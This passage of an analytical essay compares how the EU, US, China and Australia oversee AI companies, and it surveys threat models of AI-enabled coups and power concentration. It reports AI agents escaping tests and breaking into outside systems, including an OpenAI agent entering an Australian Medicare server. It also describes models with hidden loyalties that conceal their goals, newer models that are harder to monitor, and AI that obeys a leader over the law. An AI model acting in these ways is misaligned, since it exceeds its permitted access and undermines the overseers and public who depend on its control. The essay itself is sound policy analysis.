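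The United States has similar alliances. Until May 2025, Musk had influence over federal agencies, and Trump had a rich supporter who would attack the bureaucracy for him. Companies that accept the Pentagon's terms get contracts and the president's goodwill, while the military gets AI whose use the supplier can't veto. Neither side has to give way in such a bargain, but taxpayers, competitors or the targets of surveillance may lose from it, and they often don't know enough about it to object.

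The record of open conflicts is a biased sample, because an owner who expects to lose will usually obey before anyone notices a disagreement, and an official who expects a company to defeat a new tax may never propose it. Conflicts become public mainly when one side misjudges the other or decides to make an example of it. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

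The bias could be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose that 100 owners each want a favourable rule. Private lobbying gets it for 95 of them, and the other five fight the government openly, with four losing. Someone who studied only the open fights would conclude that owners lose 80% of the time, even though 96 of the 100 got what they wanted. The opposite error is possible if most owners quietly give the government whatever it asks for.

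Researchers can look for quiet influence in lobbying records, or compare opinion surveys with policy, as Gilens and Page did. Neither method would detect a bill that legislators were afraid to write. It is also hard to learn what other AI companies conceded to the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic's refusal led to a lawsuit that made months of private emails public, while a company that signed the contract left no comparable evidence.

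## Laws on AI and their enforcement in democracies and autocracies

Outsiders can find little evidence of a private bargain between an AI company and a government unless they have the legal power to demand documents. Laws on AI can give regulators, courts or parliaments that power and let them punish a company that hides something. The table describes the situation in early December 2026 and has a separate row for challenges to the government's own use of AI.

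| Question | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information from a developer? | The European Commission | State governments, the Federal Trade Commission, committees of Congress and courts | The internet regulator, the police, other ministries and the Communist Party |
| Who can stop or punish a developer? | The Commission, by restricting a model or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover | States, mostly with small fines; federal agencies under older laws; courts | The same bodies, before a model's release or at any time afterwards |
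| Who can challenge the government's own use of AI? | Courts, data protection authorities, parliaments and voters, with weaker checks on national security | Courts, legislatures and voters, with weaker checks on secret programmes | Higher officials; courts hear some complaints but answer to the party |
| How fast have they acted? | Over five years from the proposed law to powers over developers, then three weeks to the first requests for information | No general federal law by the autumn of 2026; California's law took effect 15 months after its governor vetoed a stricter one | Binding rules on chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release |

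### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021, but its powers over the developers of general-purpose models did not take effect until 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual revenue of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of sales.

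So far the Commission has used these powers to request information. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked developers how outside experts test their models and how the companies monitor models after release. In early November it was still analysing their replies.

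On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had lost control of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

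Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A legal right to information is of little use when the company doesn't have the information either. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

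It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Although the law covers tests in real-world conditions, it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubted that the law applied, while a Commission official argued that it could apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a violation nor imposed a penalty. Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first and investigations can follow.

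The law is clearer on harms that almost everyone condemns. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. People can complain to a regulator or go directly to court (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission used another law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that make such images.

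The AI Act gives governments more leeway than companies. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing terrorist attacks. From December 2027, public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's rights before using them, and report the results to a supervisory authority. The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that uses software only for national security is therefore exempt, even if a police force using the same software to look for burglars must follow the Act.

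Other laws still apply to intelligence services. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU country, found that Britain's secret mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. Campaigners brought the case only after the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents in 2013, and the ruling came eight years after the leak.

### The United States

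In the United States, the states have written most of the rules for AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. State law also protects employees who warn the authorities about such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

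The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $70 billion earns in less than eight minutes. New York's limit is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state laws are therefore more likely to affect companies by forcing them to publish information that journalists, investors and voters can use than by fining them.

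Illinois took a different approach with a 2008 law that lets people sue companies for collecting their fingerprints or face scans without permission. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation in California or New York. The facial recognition company Clearview AI settled another in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. But the Illinois law exempts state and local government. Clearview agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years, though it could still sell to federal agencies and to police elsewhere.

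Federal policy has moved towards fewer requirements. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled an order by his predecessor that had made developers share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal those laws himself, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

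On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page document calls for four layers of checks in each company:

- controls to monitor what models can do and to keep them from hacking other systems
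- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is a voluntary promise that nobody can enforce, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. A company can choose an auditor that asks easy questions, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

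The accord may still have some effect. Directors who have received a warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can also act against companies that deceive customers, so a signatory that advertised its safety checks without carrying them out might face a case under existing law. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

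The FTC can demand documents without first accusing a company of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. But the agency has become less independent of the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, although federal law allowed him to remove them only for misconduct or neglect.

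Congressional committees can also demand documents and testimony. In August 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of Meta after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt with children. Congress can't fine a company, but it can expose what the company did and change the law. Democrats won the election, so from January they will choose what the committees investigate. The president's opponents will then be able to demand documents from both AI companies and the agencies that use their products.

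Courts are the strongest check on the government's own use of AI, as they were when Anthropic sued the Department of Defense. But someone has to sue, which is difficult if the government keeps its use of AI secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to reject a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who sued couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. People whom a secret AI system puts on a list would have the same problem.

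### China

China's government regulated chatbots sooner than any large democracy did. It published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and put the final rules into force that August. Companies have to register public chatbots and assess the risks of the models behind them. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments is unusually specific. For example, testers should ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers should be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit is meant to stop companies from making a model safe by having it refuse everything.

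Chinese rules also protect people from companies. Developers must label AI-generated content. The government has regulated chatbots that imitate human companions. A December 2025 draft of the rules required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took action against more than 3,500 AI products. Some of these rules would be popular in a democracy, and parents in China may be glad that officials can impose them quickly.

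Chinese companies have some influence over the rules. The April 2023 draft of the chatbot rules would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. After companies and legal scholars criticised this, the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so it wouldn't cover an unreleased agent that escaped during a test. This exemption resembles the gap that lawyers see in Europe, though Chinese officials would have other ways to punish the company.

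The Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to rely on published rules. Large private companies have party committees, and some have sold the state a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist intelligence work. The crackdown on Ant Group showed other founders how quickly officials could act without a court's approval.

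These powers give the party strong control over companies, but they don't make the party accountable to the public. Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that made visitors scan their faces to get in. In 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. He could not have got a similar ruling against the national police for using facial recognition to find dissidents. China's data protection law covers government agencies too, but if an agency breaks it, only another part of the government can order a correction. Citizens can sue agencies over some decisions, but the party controls judges' careers, and no court can penalise the party itself.

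Officials who misuse AI can still get into serious trouble. The party's discipline commission punishes hundreds of thousands of people a year, but it answers to the party leadership. It may stop a local police chief from selling surveillance data, but it may also punish him for refusing to spy on a critic. Nobody outside the party can make its leaders explain their conduct or punish them for it.

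### Hungary as an electoral autocracy

In 2025 Hungary was an electoral autocracy that was also subject to EU law. That March its parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition had come into force a month earlier, and civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian law violated it. But the ban was not certain to protect the marchers. If police photographed them and compared the pictures with a database later, the government could argue that the recognition wasn't live.

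More than 100,000 people marched through Budapest in June 2025, and the police later announced that they wouldn't fine the participants. The size of the crowd may have influenced that decision more than EU law did. Software can match 100,000 faces, but officials would still have had to issue the fines and hear the appeals, and the government faced an election the following year. A protester in China would have had no outside court to appeal to and no election that the ruling party might lose.

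### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an unreleased system without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, where it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

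Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from official emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
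| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and messages | 157 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the breach almost two months later, during a review of past tests, and then waited four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It sent that first notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open the email and several more days to confirm the weakness.

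OpenAI and Anthropic did not attend an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Both appeared before a different committee five days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States.

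Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical people, when they should also have told ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from at least four other federal or state government websites.

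At the hearing, OpenAI gave an explanation and promised to report incidents sooner. It had already begun to do so, telling the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. But it has not paid any penalty. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It isn't clear that the breach broke any Australian law, because OpenAI didn't intend it and criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness.

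Australia's government plans an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large fines. Companies would have to let independent experts check their models and quickly notify the government when something goes wrong. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI from doing harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Parliament won't receive the legislation until 2027. Until then, companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends notes in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

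The plans could become weaker before they become law. The review's recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also hasn't announced how large the fines would be, according to Boston 25 News's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

Existing laws elsewhere might not have done much better. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. In Europe, OpenAI has signed a voluntary code that calls on signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that a model was involved. If that deadline had applied in Australia, the government would have heard about the breach by mid-August. But Europeans would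 still have had to settle whether the rules cover an unreleased model.

Australians also have questions for their government, such as why it didn't notice an attack on its server for almost three months. The prime minister's department ran the review, and Services Australia, the agency that had missed the breach, took part in it. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons. Australians know how officials handled OpenAI's email mainly because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. Parliament thus obtained information about both the company and the government, but it can't yet read the review's findings.

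### Slow enforcement and industry influence

All these cases lend some support to critics who think democracies are too slow to control AI companies. The EU took more than five years to get its powers over developers and has not used them to fine any. Australia had no law that clearly covered an AI agent breaking into its server, and the American federal government has settled for a promise. Models change much faster than laws, and a company could gain a decisive lead while legislators are still debating definitions.

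A second complaint is that governments don't want to act because they depend on the industry. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill would have required outside audits and let the state sue companies whose models caused severe harm. The law he signed a year later requires no outside audits and carries much smaller penalties. Australia's government wants AI companies to train their models in the country, partly because it expects this to give it more influence over them, but a government may hesitate to prosecute companies it is trying to attract.

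OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may mean it, since clear rules would spare them from guessing what to disclose. But reporting costs them much less than liability for damage would, so their support doesn't show that they would accept stronger rules. Support for a law that allowed large fines or let a regulator stop the release of a model would be better evidence.

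These governments also did things that are hard to explain if the companies had captured them. Australia's prime minister publicly criticised a company whose investment he wanted. American senators voted almost unanimously against stopping state AI laws, and California passed a law after its first attempt failed. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions after finding it still lacked an overall picture. These governments acted slowly, but they usually moved towards more control, and public anger helped. Virkkunen and her colleagues now hope that the American election results will make a global agreement on AI easier.

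Australia's decisions in 2027 will make it clearer whether the delay reflects ordinary democratic caution or capture. It will look more like caution if parliament passes a law with real penalties and a regulator that can inspect models, and more like capture if the law lets companies choose their own inspectors and report only what they consider serious.

Comparing countries by their visible failures also favors autocracies. The world knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI disclosed it, a prime minister announced it, journalists investigated it and a parliament held hearings. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a Chinese health database, officials could deal with the company quickly and forbid newspapers to report the breach. The absence of similar stories from China could mean that its developers have better controls, that their agents are less capable or that nobody is allowed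 to write about such incidents.

### Rulers' information problem

An autocrat who controls every AI company may still get bad advice from their products. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could worsen the long-standing difficulty autocracies have in getting honest information. Citizens are afraid to criticise the government, and officials report good news to their superiors to protect their careers. Software trained on this distorted information learns the same errors, but its conclusions look objective, so a ruler may trust them more than he would trust a nervous official.

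Suppose 1,000 people in each of two towns are angry about corruption. In the first town, 40% of them complain online, but in the second, where police have arrested critics, only 5% do. Software that counts complaints finds 400 in the first town and 50 in the second, so it rates the second as much less corrupt. If the ruler promotes the second town's officials, officials elsewhere will copy their methods. The next year's figures will look even better, and the ruler will have less reason to doubt the software.

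Democracies can make the same kind of mistake. If software sends police to districts with many recorded crimes, the officers will record more crimes there, which seems to confirm the software's prediction. Farrell, Newman and Wallace think democracies can correct such errors more easily because journalists, researchers and the people affected can object. They expect AI to harm democracies mainly by making it harder for citizens to agree on facts.

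Luis Martínez found evidence of the underlying problem in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of the growth in their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies, and he estimated that autocracies exaggerated their yearly growth by about 35%. The study can't show whether rulers believe their own figures, since some may order the exaggeration to impress foreigners or their own people.

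Martínez's method also suggests how AI could help an autocrat. Satellite images, bank payments and electricity meter readings record what happens without relying on what people report. Software that combined them could show him that a province is poorer than its governor claims. He could also keep an uncensored AI system for his own use while the public gets a censored one.

Such data measure behaviour better than they measure loyalty. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled to support him. Cameras and sensors would have recorded an impressive turnout, but people in the crowd began to boo, and he fled the capital the next day. A system that read private messages might have warned him, but people write more carefully once they know that someone is reading their messages.

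China's leaders have sometimes learned from open protest. In December 2022, less than two weeks after demonstrations in several cities, they dropped most of their strict COVID controls. The virus was already spreading too widely to contain, so the protests may not have been decisive. But if facial recognition and censored chatbots had kept the protesters at home, the leaders would have had one less warning that the policy was failing.

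A misinformed autocrat can stay in power. He can ruin an economy for decades while his police protect him, and AI could help them do so. The information problem is therefore a stronger reason to expect bad decisions than to expect the end of his rule. Those decisions may also harm other countries, for example if he invades a neighbour because his software wrongly predicted that it would surrender within a week.

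## Threat models and probability estimates: company leaders or heads of government

Autocrats and company heads need people to carry out their decisions. Nobody has built AI that could replace those people throughout an army or a government, so researchers can't observe what someone would do with it. They write threat models instead. A threat model starts with a person and a goal, such as a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. It then lists the steps he would have to take, what the AI would need to do at each step, and who could stop him.

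Threat models can be useful even if nobody knows how likely the threats are. If several plans all require an army's drones to obey one person, a rule against that would block all of them. But a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added step is another chance to fail. If a plan has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 24% chance. At 60% per step, the chance falls to 13%.

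### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The fullest threat model of an AI-enabled coup is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and can control robots that could replace soldiers. AI has since beaten expert persuaders in experiments, but it can't yet replace an army.

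They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of such a system, if each copy needed as much computing as a human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This number is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers today are equivalent to at most 100,000 brains. But a coup would need far fewer than a billion AI workers.

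Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

AI loyal to an office-holder mostly helps people who already run a state. A ruler has to win and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but a developer could train AI soldiers to obey whoever holds a certain office. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, since many people will want military AI to follow the law. They worry more about unclear instructions. For example, an army that fears war might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first. If the head of state gave an illegal order, some robots might follow it.

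A president could also do this without robots. He could replace civil servants with AI that puts his instructions first and does little to check whether they are legal, then use it to watch opponents and spread propaganda. In a company, an AI that replaced senior engineers might follow any legal instruction, including some that a human engineer would refuse on ethical grounds.

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users and obey the law while secretly serving someone else. Company leaders are the main concern because they control its training, though officials and foreign governments might also try to create such a loyalty. The danger grows if AI has already replaced the employees who would have noticed. AI systems help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could spread from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the army buys. Researchers have built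 experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, which shows that concealment is possible but not that it would survive years of retraining and outside testing.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could help either a company leader or an official seize power. An executive might keep a new model to himself for security reasons, or a minister might demand sole use of it. Either could ask it to design weapons, break into military systems or find gaps in the constitution, without human staff who might leak the plan. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. Exclusive access would also make the other two methods easier. A president could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company leader could use it to hide a system's loyalty from inspectors.

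Once in power, the new ruler could replace even his closest supporters with AI, and strikes against him would have little effect. If his country led the world in AI, he might go on to dominate other countries. All of this could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, though in an autocracy the coup would replace one unaccountable ruler with another who might be harder to remove.

### How a company could become stronger than its government

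A company could also gain power over a state without planning a coup. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's AI became far better than all the rest, the police and the army might have to rely on that company even for protection against its own systems.

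This outcome depends on several conditions:

- AI greatly speeds up AI research, a scenario known as a fast takeoff.
- One company is a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as human researchers at improving AI.
- The government comes to depend on the leading company's AI, or the company keeps its best AI for itself and uses it to develop weapons.
- The AI obeys the company or its chief executive rather than the law.

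When AI speeds up research, a short lead becomes a bigger advantage. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals. At the usual pace of research, its AI is better by three months' worth of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster, the same three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so a company could gain this advantage with a lead no longer than companies already have.

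Experts disagree about whether research will speed up that much. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a million AI researchers might be of little use if they all had to wait for the same computers.

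The government would also have to fail to act while it was still stronger than the company. In 2026, in a dispute over contract restrictions, the American government sanctioned Anthropic within three days of giving it an ultimatum. It would probably react at least as fast to a company that threatened its army. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. But a government that already depends on one company for its defence can't easily punish it, for the same reason that Trump didn't cancel SpaceX's contracts.

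### A 23% estimate and its parts

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay posted under a username in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at 23%. This assumes that someone develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

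Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two largest routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates their chances lower mostly because the company's own government could notice the threat and is strong enough to stop it.

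The table combines these routes with the ones that Forethought's coup researchers and Cotra describe.

| Route | Who leads it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Head of government | The United States has much more computing power than China |
| A democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company | Head of government and company leader | Courts, legislators, rival companies and employees could expose or block the plan |
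| A head of state orders an automated army to keep him in power | Head of government | The army may insist on systems that put the law first |
| A company leader hides loyalties in AI that the state buys | Company leader | Auditors may find them, and other suppliers' systems may resist |
| A company keeps its best AI and builds weapons with it | Company leader | The government may notice in time and step in |

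nonplus made the estimates by combining gut feelings about the totals with a simple model. The inputs to the model are also gut feelings, but about smaller questions. Breaking a large question into smaller ones can expose mistakes, for instance if someone's guesses about the parts add up to more than their guess about the whole. It doesn't turn the guesses into measurements, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them.

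The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Neither is certain, so it is not the overall chance of this happening. Christiano thinks there would be a roughly even chance of AI itself taking over if companies built it as fast as they could. If the chance of solving alignment were 50%, for illustration, the overall chance would be 11.5% even if superintelligence were certain. Someone could also seize power with AI that only seemed obedient, which would raise that figure, but the AI might later take power from them.

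### Assumptions that could reverse the ranking

If company leaders acting alone account for 8 of the 23 percentage points, routes that involve a head of government can account for at most 15. A small change in these estimates would close that gap.

The risk from company leaders depends first on whether governments would notice in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 40% chance of becoming strong enough to try to seize power, and that its government then has a 20% chance of failing to stop it. The chance of a takeover is then 8%. If the government's chance of failure were 40%, the chance of a takeover would be 16%, slightly more than for all the routes through heads of government combined. A secretive company, a distracted government or a very fast takeoff could each raise the government's chance of failure that much.

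The ranking also depends on how we count alliances. If a president and a chief executive seize power together, we count that as a route through a head of government, although the company leader is just as necessary. If such alliances made up 7 of the 15 points, company leaders would be involved in 15 points of risk, the same as heads of government.

Similarly, if the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies made up 7 of the 15 points, anyone who thought that route impossible would put heads of government at 8 points, the same as company leaders acting alone. Avi Parrack gives one reason to think the route is unlikely in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), the newsletter that also published the 23% estimate. He calculates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Spies could erase a research lead of a few months overnight by copying an American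 model, but they couldn't copy the data centres. China could still build its own over the course of a century.

Seizing one powerful country would also not be enough to control the future. Forethought considered whether a country could dominate the others by building up industry in space first and shooting down rivals' rockets as they launch. A system to attempt this might cost $150 billion to $390 billion. Forethought's researchers thought there was only about a 5% chance that the leading country could dominate everyone else this way, partly because rivals could attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. A person who seized power in Washington or Beijing would face the same resistance from abroad, unless AI had already made that country much stronger than the others.

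### What AI researchers worry about

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Asked about possible harms over the next 30 years, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality by mainly benefiting certain people.

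A gap of two percentage points is too small to show that researchers worry more about rulers than about wealth. They also weren't asked to compare the two or to say how likely either was. Inequality can grow without enabling a company leader to overrule a government, and a ruler can use AI to control people without concentrating power further. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of coups. The survey took place in late 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and only about 15% of those invited took part.

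Some people who dismiss the danger of AI taking over still worry about who controls it. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will shape all the information people receive. He didn't say whether companies or governments were more likely to capture it.

### Objections to the estimates

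Some critics of such estimates object to giving any numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument about human extinction. A weather forecaster's method can be checked against thousands of earlier forecasts, but there is no record of past superintelligences to check a method against. AI as Normal Technology therefore argues that a percentage makes a guess look more reliable than it is, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers nobody can justify. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, distinguishes risk, where we can estimate the odds from past cases, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases. It accepts numbers as long as everyone understands that they express someone's confidence.

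The survey of AI researchers shows how unreliable such answers can be. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. An interviewee on TVW cited only the 10%.

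The same problem affects the 23% estimate. But with or without such estimates, a government deciding whether to nationalise an AI company has to judge whether officials or executives are more likely to abuse it, and it can't wait for data. The most useful part of the estimate is probably the reasoning about obstacles, because people can debate whether a government would notice a company's plans without agreeing on a percentage.

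Another objection is that plotters would struggle to keep their plan secret, because hundreds of engineers work on a leading model and any of them could talk to a journalist. Forethought replies that AI may replace many of those engineers first. Secrecy would then depend on the AI. A leader might not be able to keep a large group of AI systems to a careful plan, since OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its own agent had broken into an Australian government website. The incident also suggests that an outside inspector could miss a lot.

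Armies may be slow to adopt AI because soldiers have to test new weapons, learn to use them and come to trust them, which can take decades. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will actually do half of office jobs less than three years after it becomes able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years. Armies could take longer because a mistake can kill people. But a threat of war might make them hurry, and a few automated units near the capital could be enough for a coup even if the rest of the army were human. Slow adoption would delay a company that secretly built its own weapons less than it would delay a president who wanted an obedient army.

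Rival AI systems could also stop a plotter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope without much trouble. If three companies had similar systems, the government could use two of them to defend itself against the third. Rival systems would offer less protection against a president, who could order all three companies to help him. They also wouldn't help if one company got years ahead of the others before anyone reacted.

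Coup scenarios could also make company leaders look less dangerous than they are, because owners might not need to defeat the state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans keep voting and grow richer, and the candidate who promises the most money wins. In that future, a handful of oligarchs secretly decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence without any oligarchs planning it. A government that stops a company from building weapons may not act against either outcome, because no one breaks the law and many voters are satisfied.

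### Safeguards against executives and officials

Most proposed safeguards work better against company leaders than against heads of government, because the government has to enforce them.

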